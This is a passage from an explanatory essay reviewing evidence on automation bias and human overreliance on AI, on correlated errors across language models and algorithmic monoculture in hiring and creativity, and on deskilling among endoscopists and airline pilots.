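Even people who take the time to check can miss errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) studies the resulting behaviour, which it calls overreliance. People overrely on AI when they accept a wrong output or delegate something they should have done themselves. They may do this even if they don't trust the AI much. For example, someone short of time or attention may accept an answer they doubt.

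Language models make the problem worse because their wrong answers are often as fluent and confident as their right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that an AI model had invented. The lawyers had the training to catch the error, and a search for the cases would have exposed it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators can't be relied on to spot rare faults. Studies of attention had found that even a highly motivated person can't stay alert for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect these faults, and then somebody must notice if the alarm fails.

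Bainbridge also pointed out that a computer can decide faster than the operator and consider more factors. The operator cannot follow each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the plant's designers chose a computer because human judgment was worse, the operator has little basis for overruling it.

Bainbridge's argument implies that people will miss a larger share of errors as AI improves, because errors become rarer. The total number of uncaught errors can still fall. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, and its reviewers go from catching 80% of errors to catching 30%. The share of tasks with an uncaught error then falls from 0.4% to 0.07%. In a jagged stall, the AI would keep making errors at the same rate while reviewers could keep getting more used to it and less attentive, so the share of tasks with an uncaught error could rise.

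Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argued in a Military Times article about AI that a "human in the loop" who only approves a machine's actions provides only the appearance of oversight. Dickerson's main example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine introduced in 1982. It stopped so often, with such unclear error messages, that operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, dozens or even hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Six overdose accidents, three of them fatal, occurred before investigators traced the software faults.

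More attentive operators might not have prevented all of this, because the messages did little to distinguish dangerous faults from harmless ones. Adding information doesn't always help, either. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews evidence that detailed explanations of an AI's output can overwhelm people and make them more likely to accept it, and that people who get too many warnings start to ignore them.

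### Evidence from experiments and incidents

The largest meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two on decision tasks and when the AI was better alone, but to do better than either when people were better alone. This suggests that people often couldn't tell when the AI was right, so they rejected some good answers and accepted some bad ones.

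Margondai and colleagues point out that most of these experiments came before today's language models, and that many used simple systems that sorted cases into categories. The results also varied enormously between studies, with an estimated 97.7% of the variation (the I² statistic) reflecting real differences rather than chance. The average result is therefore a weak guide to how well an engineer can review the work of a 2026 coding agent.

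Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure of a reviewer. A reviewer who wrongly rejects several good answers but stops one $5,000 error could lower a team's accuracy and still save money. An experiment on review would therefore have to measure how much each kind of mistake costs.

A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues summarise, covered 319 knowledge workers and 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Automation bias could explain this, but so could a sensible decision to spend less time checking a tool that usually works. People's reports of their own thinking may also be inaccurate. We would learn much more by planting known errors in a current agent's work and counting how many its users catch.

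Overreliance is hard to measure outside such experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to track it through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They had three language models label 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three gave it that label. One of the researchers checked the models' ratings. The number of overreliance incidents rose as AI spread, and their share of all incidents stayed substantial.

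The database contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported. It doesn't record how often people used AI without trouble, so the rising count cannot show whether the average user has become more careless. Overreliance is also harder to judge with conversational AI, because an answer can be partly right or a matter of opinion. Researchers can tell whether a doctor wrongly accepted an AI's diagnosis, but they may have no agreed standard for whether someone relied too much on its career advice.

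### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Dickerson's article cites a series of outages at Amazon, which illustrate how a person can fail to stop an AI's error and how hard it is to establish what went wrong. Four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week in early March 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Roytburg describes. During one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Rogelberg notes that more than 22,000 users reported problems that month on Downdetector, a site that tracks outages.

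Amazon discussed the incidents at a meeting the following week. A document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that the phrase was removed before the meeting.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says the incidents were unrelated, only one involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, and that this was the real cause and had nothing to do with AI.

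Even by Amazon's account, the AI's advice went through an engineer before it affected the website, and the engineer did not catch the error. The engineer could perhaps have looked up the wiki page and seen that it was out of date, but an AI tool is useful largely because it saves people from looking things up. Neither Amazon nor the two Fortune reports describe a second person reviewing the change before it took effect, so the case is evidence about an engineer checking an AI's advice, not about formal code review.

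NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon's AI tool Q contributed to a disruption on 2 March in which customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The disruption reportedly led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. This is probably the incident Amazon describes, although Amazon does not give its date.

Whether to blame the AI is partly a matter of emphasis. Better advice would have prevented this mistake, and better limits on how far a change could spread would have limited the damage. Amazon similarly attributed an earlier disruption at its cloud division, in December 2025, to a user's error in setting access controls, according to GeekWire. When a person acts on an AI tool's advice, a failure can nearly always be called human error. Records that count such failures only as human error will understate how often bad AI output contributed.

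The evidence is firm for one AI-related outage in March. The deleted phrase suggests that some people at Amazon saw a wider pattern, but it doesn't show how many failures AI contributed to or whether engineers working without AI would have caused fewer.

### When mistakes are cheap or firms learn from them

The consultant example assumes an expensive error that goes unnoticed until it does harm, but many errors are cheap, easy to see and easy to undo. A programmer whose tests catch a bug within minutes might lose $200 instead of $5,000. At the same 2% error rate, the expected loss is $4, so delegation saves society $16 per task. Using an AI that often fails makes sense in such cases, and a rule requiring people to check everything would waste their time.

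People also seem to avoid handing over the riskiest work. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations, and human experts checked some of the ratings. The models rated how much an expert would save by working with AI on each task, after allowing for oversight, and how much the risk of harm would rise. Only one of the 74 tasks rated high in risk was also rated high in savings. The researchers then compared the ratings with data on how people use Claude. Most of the conversations that matched the rated tasks involved high savings and medium risk, and very few involved high risk.

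This is reassuring about which tasks people choose, but it does not show whether they check the results. Medium risk still matters, because the models flagged misinformation as a risk for every task in that group. Chawla and colleagues also studied 108 healthcare and legal occupations and found that the risks outweighed the savings in 99 of them. People in those jobs who delegate as freely as web developers do would take much larger risks.

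Firms that suffer losses also have a reason to tighten their checks, as Amazon did. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for the retail site's infrastructure, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. NDTV describes a 90-day safety reset in which engineers must document critical changes, use automated tools that enforce fixed reliability rules, and have two people review their work before they change code.

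Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts can be true if the two-person rule applies to all code changes, whether or not AI wrote them. Either way, the extra review takes staff time, and Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October and January. The 90-day measure may also lapse once the outages stop and the checks start to look unnecessary.

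An individual engineer at Amazon bears little of the cost of an outage, but Amazon bears a large share because it loses sales. It also finds out within minutes, because shoppers can't buy anything. Firms have much less reason to correct errors that hurt other people and that nobody traces back to them. If an employer's screening software wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant misses out on a job and the employer will probably never find out.

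## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

Different AI systems make the same mistakes much more often than they would if their errors were independent. This is partly because some questions are hard for every system, and it is difficult to tell how much of the overlap has other causes.

Shared mistakes matter even when the average error rate stays the same. For example, 1,000 hospitals might each rely on an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about 10 hospitals have a failure on a typical day, and they can send patients to their neighbours. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 systems fail on the same days, and no hospital can send its patients to a neighbour.

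Most real situations lie between these extremes. If each of $N$ systems fails with probability $p$, and $r$ is the average correlation between the failures of any two, the number of failures has a variance of

$$N p(1-p)\left[1+(N-1)r\right]$$

For the hospitals, the standard deviation is about 3 failures a day when $r$ is 0, and about 32 when $r$ is 0.1. With this many systems, even a weak correlation makes very bad days much more likely. This matters when each extra failure does more damage than the last, for example because spare beds have run out. If harm grew in proportion to the number of failures, the correlation wouldn't matter, because the total number of failures over the years is the same with or without it.

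*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay submitted for a Cambridge risk prize, simulates a firm of 200 employees who defer to the same AI. Their average errors fell by 38%, but the firm's worst quarterly losses rose by 56%. Some of that rise comes from assuming that the AI does worst in the same quarters that outside shocks hit the firm. The simulation shows that averages can improve while the worst cases get worse, but not how often this happens in real firms.

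In the hospital example, systems fail at the same time. Researchers have mostly studied whether models fail on the same cases, because they can test this by giving many models the same questions. A model that misjudges a rare drug interaction will tend to do so at every hospital that uses it, though perhaps on different days.

### What is a second opinion worth?

Users can guard against an AI's errors by checking its answers with another AI. If two models are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, both are wrong on 7.9%, so the second model catches only about a fifth of the first one's errors.

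The effective number of independent opinions extends this idea to larger groups:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. The average of $N$ correlated votes, each right with probability $p$, has a variance of $p(1-p)[1+(N-1)r]/N$. The average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes has a variance of $p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}$, and setting the two equal gives the formula. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective number approaches $1/r$ as more models are added but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, the effective number for a thousand models is just under two.

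Measurements show that a panel of models is worth far fewer independent evaluations than it has members. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography, and their combined answers were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth two. The formula for the number of independent evaluations assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cautions that the formula's ceiling on that number may not hold when some pairs are much more alike than others.

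Forecasting gives an even lower figure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had known answers by then. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The result barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

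Spiro compares the models' error correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, at which three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters. But 0.77 overstates what the models have in common, because an outcome that nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters' answers vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions where half the outcomes are "yes". Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. A fair comparison would measure the errors of individual people on the same 568 questions.

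### How often do models choose the same wrong answer?

Multiple-choice tests give a more direct measure of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. This avoids counting two models as alike just because both are usually right.

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance. On Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both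 got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when from different companies. The researchers' regression for Helm implies that two average models from different companies would agree on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%. Being from the same company added only about 2 percentage points on Helm. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or architecture mattered more than this difference in accuracy.

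Shared errors can become less common even as correlation rises, because more accurate models make fewer errors. If two models are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on about 10% of cases. If their error rates fall to 5% and the correlation doubles to 0.8, both are wrong on about 4%. In a jagged stall, error rates would stop falling, so any further rise in correlation would increase the number of shared errors.

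Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as right, and it especially overrated models from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the judge was wrong. This is a reason for caution about having Claude review code that Claude wrote, as Anthropic did in the Bun project, although reviewing code is quite different from marking multiple-choice answers.

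### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Two models may often fail on the same questions only because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, and on any given question their errors are independent. Each model is wrong on 40% of the test, and multiplying those rates gives an expected 16% of questions that both get wrong. The true figure is 25%, because the errors cluster on the hard questions.

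Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with this in mind. (Garg also worked on the study with Kim.) They used item response theory, a method for analysing exams, in which the chance that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how well the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The team treated each answer option as a separate item, which accounts for wrong options that attract all models. Including difficulty shrank the excess correlation substantially and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

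This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models themselves. If every model shares a weakness, the questions they all fail because of it will look hard. To show this, Jo and colleagues first analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm and found almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other companies, excess correlation appeared among the OpenAI models, because the new models succeeded on some questions that the OpenAI models had failed.

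Jo and colleagues find the Helm data inconclusive. The Hugging Face data are more informative because models there fall into clusters that seem to reflect their developer and model family rather than their strengths in areas such as mathematics or reading. The team sees this as evidence of some genuine monoculture, meaning reliance on models that behave alike. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so researchers need to justify their choice of baseline by more than how well it fits.

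If two AI models fail on the same questions, using one to check the other will not catch those errors, whatever the cause of the correlation. The cause matters more when deciding whether to involve a person. People may also fail on questions that are hard for everyone, but they might succeed where the models share a gap in their training. When deciding whether to delegate work to an AI, the most useful comparison is therefore often with the people it would replace, tested on the same cases.

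### Do newer models still share errors?

The models in the Kim study date from 2024 or earlier, and Spiro's three models are also old. Tests from 2026 mostly show shared errors too, but these tests are much smaller or have cruder baselines.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 both missed the same 12 questions and gave the same wrong answer to six of them (50%), compared with an expected 27%. With so few questions, this difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.07$). GPT-4.1 also shared more wrong answers than expected with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and those results were statistically significant. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared, so a user could not have spotted these errors by checking how confident the models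 were or whether they agreed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right on about 98% of questions. The 87% figure doesn't account for some wrong options being unusually tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match anyway. According to its title, diversity in the processes behind models' answers still predicts correlated failure.

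*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), by contrast, gave models 62 tasks and found almost no correlation between the errors of Claude and Gemini (0.12, or 0.09 after allowing for differences between questions). These were the two best models in the test, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models made the most similar errors. Other models in the test did share patterns of error. Sixty-two tasks are few, but the result suggests that two strong models can differ enough on some kinds of work to serve as a check on each other. It would help if leaderboard operators, who already have the data, routinely published how often models fail together, as Kim and colleagues recommend.

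### When employers use the same algorithm

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. Firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking, including the same errors, while human evaluators err independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

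The firm that hires first always benefits from a more accurate ranking. The firm that hires second is at a disadvantage if both use the algorithm, because it gets the algorithm's second choice instead of an independent assessor's first choice. The more accurate the first firm's ranking, the weaker the candidates left for the second. The table gives invented figures for the average quality of a firm's hire, from 0 to 100.

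| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 77 | 76 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 80.5 | 76.5 |

Each firm hires better people by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each averages 76.5, lower than the 77 each would average if neither used it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose to use even though both would do better if neither used it. The proof requires that the firm hiring second prefer an independent ranking to a shared one of equal accuracy, and that it do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. They begin with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own human evaluator. The firm would do better if both firms used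 their own evaluators, because the less accurate rival would leave better candidates. With a very slight improvement to the algorithm, both firms adopt it, but both still do worse than if neither had.

The trap disappears if the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect one would give the firms the two best candidates. The trap is therefore most likely when an algorithm is only somewhat better than people, and a jagged stall could keep some algorithms in that range for years.

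*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that firms free to choose whether to share a hiring algorithm can suffer only a modest loss overall. In its simulations, a shared algorithm that combined many independent estimates led to the best hires, followed closely by separate algorithms, while an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically if firms take their rivals into account instead of all interviewing the same top scorers. Combining estimates in this way requires them to be independent, however, and the studies of language models suggest that independent estimates are hard to find.

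### Who gets shut out?

Applicants face a different risk, known as systemic exclusion, in which every employer rejects the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated this by having 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions, and assumed that each firm would interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used language models picked at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter.

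Using several models helped a lot, but far less than it would have if their ratings had been independent. Whether the firms used random models, models from one company or the latest model from each of five companies made only a small difference. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case rejecting them was not a mistake.

Effects on who gets interviews may not carry over to who gets jobs. Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture, where all firms use the same model, can help applicants on average. Firms still have to fill their vacancies, so about the same number of people get hired. If all the firms favour the same applicants, those applicants get several offers and can take the job they like best. Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each, and found that the people who were hired got jobs they liked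 more when all the firms used the same model.

Peng and Garg also predicted that monoculture would reduce the advantage of applying widely, and this happened in the simulation. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one when hiring was random, but only about twice as likely with a single shared model. The smaller advantage benefits people who have little time to apply for jobs.

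The average in this result covers only people who were hired. It leaves out good applicants who were rejected because the shared model underrates them, and who might have done well with an employer that used a different model. This could happen to whole groups. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that if a small group of qualified people is missing from shared training data, every model trained on that data may reject them.

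When all the firms used one randomly chosen model, they did worst at hiring the applicants the researchers rated best. They did best with the latest models, even though these were more alike than models picked at random. Accuracy can therefore matter more to employers than diversity among models, at least for the models and small set of résumés tested. An employer comparing products would have good reason to choose the most accurate one, even if its rivals already used it.

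### Do people who use AI think more alike?

If people take their ideas from similar models, their work may become more similar too. Most of the evidence comes from creative tasks. In one experiment on inventing toys, which Hatmi describes, nine people who had used ChatGPT gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas in that experiment were unique, compared with 100% of the human ideas, and calls this an extreme case.

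Hatmi also cites a meta-analysis of "379 experimental conditions" in which AI raised individual creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and reduced collective diversity by 0.86. The essay's reference leads to *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which reports both effect sizes but covers 28 studies and 127 effects. It is unclear where the 379 comes from. The diversity estimate rests on only six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 participants. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33, and the estimate falls to 0.66 without one outlier.

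A newer meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, covers 61 effects from 19 studies and finds a much smaller loss of diversity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the loss at 0.33 standard deviations. This is a better estimate than 0.86 because it draws on many more results. Even a small effect could matter if hundreds of millions of people turn to the same few models for ideas.

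How much variety is lost also depends on the model and on how people use it. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ideas for products to sell to students. The AI ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10% by customers' interest in buying, but they were more alike. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Pooling ideas from different companies' models increased variety, so the models were not interchangeable.

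In a preregistered experiment on writing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that diversity fell when AI supplied the ideas but not when it refined the writers' own ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's product ideas became more diverse after an AI asked them questions about their first attempts.

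The metaphor experiment also found that writers generally got higher ratings when they used ideas from AI. Each writer therefore had a reason to use them, even though this made the group's work less varied. Something similar seems to happen in chess. The jobs review describes a study of 52,000 players in which AI feedback improved individual play but led players towards the same openings.

The evidence that people pick up AI's errors is weaker than the evidence that AI makes their ideas less varied. Spiro looked for AI's influence on human forecasts in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining influence of AI was small and not statistically significant.

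The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out such an effect. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models'. The biggest limitation is probably that the "after" forecast for each question was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and few forecasters could have come to rely on it.

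## Does relying on AI erode human skill?

Relying on AI can erode human skill, but the evidence is stronger for people who are still learning than for experienced professionals. Learners who let AI do the work tend to know less afterwards. In the best-known study that found professionals losing skills they already had, the decline has several possible explanations besides AI, and two similar studies found no decline.

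Relying on AI may make people perform worse without it in three ways. Experts may lose a skill because they stop practising it, novices may never acquire it, and anyone may try less hard for a while after losing access to AI. These effects differ in how long they last. Someone who has merely stopped trying can start again at once, an expert who is out of practice may need a refresher course, and a novice who never learned the skill needs the whole training.

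### Experienced doctors and colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had 28 years of experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In the three months before AI arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

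The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies performed with AI, which is also below the original rate, although that difference could be due to chance. If detection fell both with and without AI, the cause may have had nothing to do with AI.

A heavier workload is one possible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Withdrawal times, which measure how long a doctor inspects the bowel while pulling the camera out, would help to test this, but the researchers did not have them.

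The Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou also worries about the mix of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), she points out that the groups before and after differed in several ways. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

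Another objection, which Margondai and colleagues repeat, is that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy would have fallen significantly if the doctors had really lost skill, but the fall was not statistically significant. This objection seems weak. The average fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is almost the same proportion as the main measure. The number of adenomas varies more between patients, so a fall of that size is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, which suggests that any extra misses were mostly less dangerous growths.

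The journal later printed several letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Budzyń study.

A newer study from Norway found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, which is quicker to record than how often they found an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

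| Norwegian endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gains, but the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case they had little chance to become dependent on it.

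Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half its endoscopy rooms. The doctors there also worked both with and without AI throughout, but their unaided detection held steady.

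But doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The two groups of patients may not have been comparable either. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the groups and agree that their results need cautious interpretation.

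Even if AI did cause the Polish decline, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, not many fewer than the 795 before, and three months is a short time to forget a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping. Doctors could quickly get into the habit of waiting for the software's markings, and they might also break that habit quickly.

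### A drop in effort

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people try less hard after losing AI help, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the reading experiment, one group could ask GPT-5 for help with five comprehension questions, while the other group worked alone. Everyone then answered three more questions without AI. The group that had had AI solved 76% of these questions and skipped 8%, while the other group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

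The other two experiments used fractions. In the first, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the earlier problems right, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before anyone could use AI. The gap shrank to 71% for the AI group and 77% for the others, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

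Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so these people are very unlikely to have forgotten how to read or do fractions. Giving up probably explains only part of the difference in correct answers. In each experiment, the difference in skipped questions was about half as large, so skipping would explain only about half the gap even if people would have solved every extra question they skipped. The people without AI had just worked through a series of problems by themselves, so they may have been better warmed up. Some people in the AI group may also have answered carelessly, since their pay did not depend on being right.

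In the second experiment, 61% of people with access to AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they did worse than the control group. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups of AI users may have differed in other ways.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their experiments don't show whether the effect lasts an hour or builds up over months of daily use. If it fades quickly, it matters mainly when a person has to take over at short notice.

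### The skills that pilots lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, which makes them a better test of slow decline in skill. A 1971 study found that flying skills fade at different rates. After four months without flying, pilots could still read their instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned to do so thoroughly, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, mental calculation and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

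Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They put 16 airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various systems. The pilots mostly flew well by hand, even though only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director shows the pilot which way to steer.)

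The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. All 16 had trained to do this, but none had practised it recently. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that only one completed the exercise without an error. Seven misjudged when they had reached the point at which to abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the system that normally warns the crew. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot noticed a problem, but only 69% checked the other instruments and 75% strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots whose regular training had included puzzling instrument readings did no better. The researchers suggest that such training may cover a few familiar failures without teaching pilots to diagnose unfamiliar ones.

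This study has no control group and no results from before the pilots came to rely on automation, so it cannot show how much their skills had declined. Some of the failures might have been too hard even for pilots who had never used a flight computer. The study did find that pilots' performance on the mental tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered while automation was flying. They thought about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was on, but only 7% of the time when they flew without it or the flight director.

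The skills that seem to fade fastest are therefore the ones people need most when they take over from a machine: knowing how far the task has got and what comes next, and recognising when something is wrong. These skills are also part of long-horizon judgment, which AI would still lack in a jagged stall. People could be losing practice at this judgment while institutions still relied on them for it.

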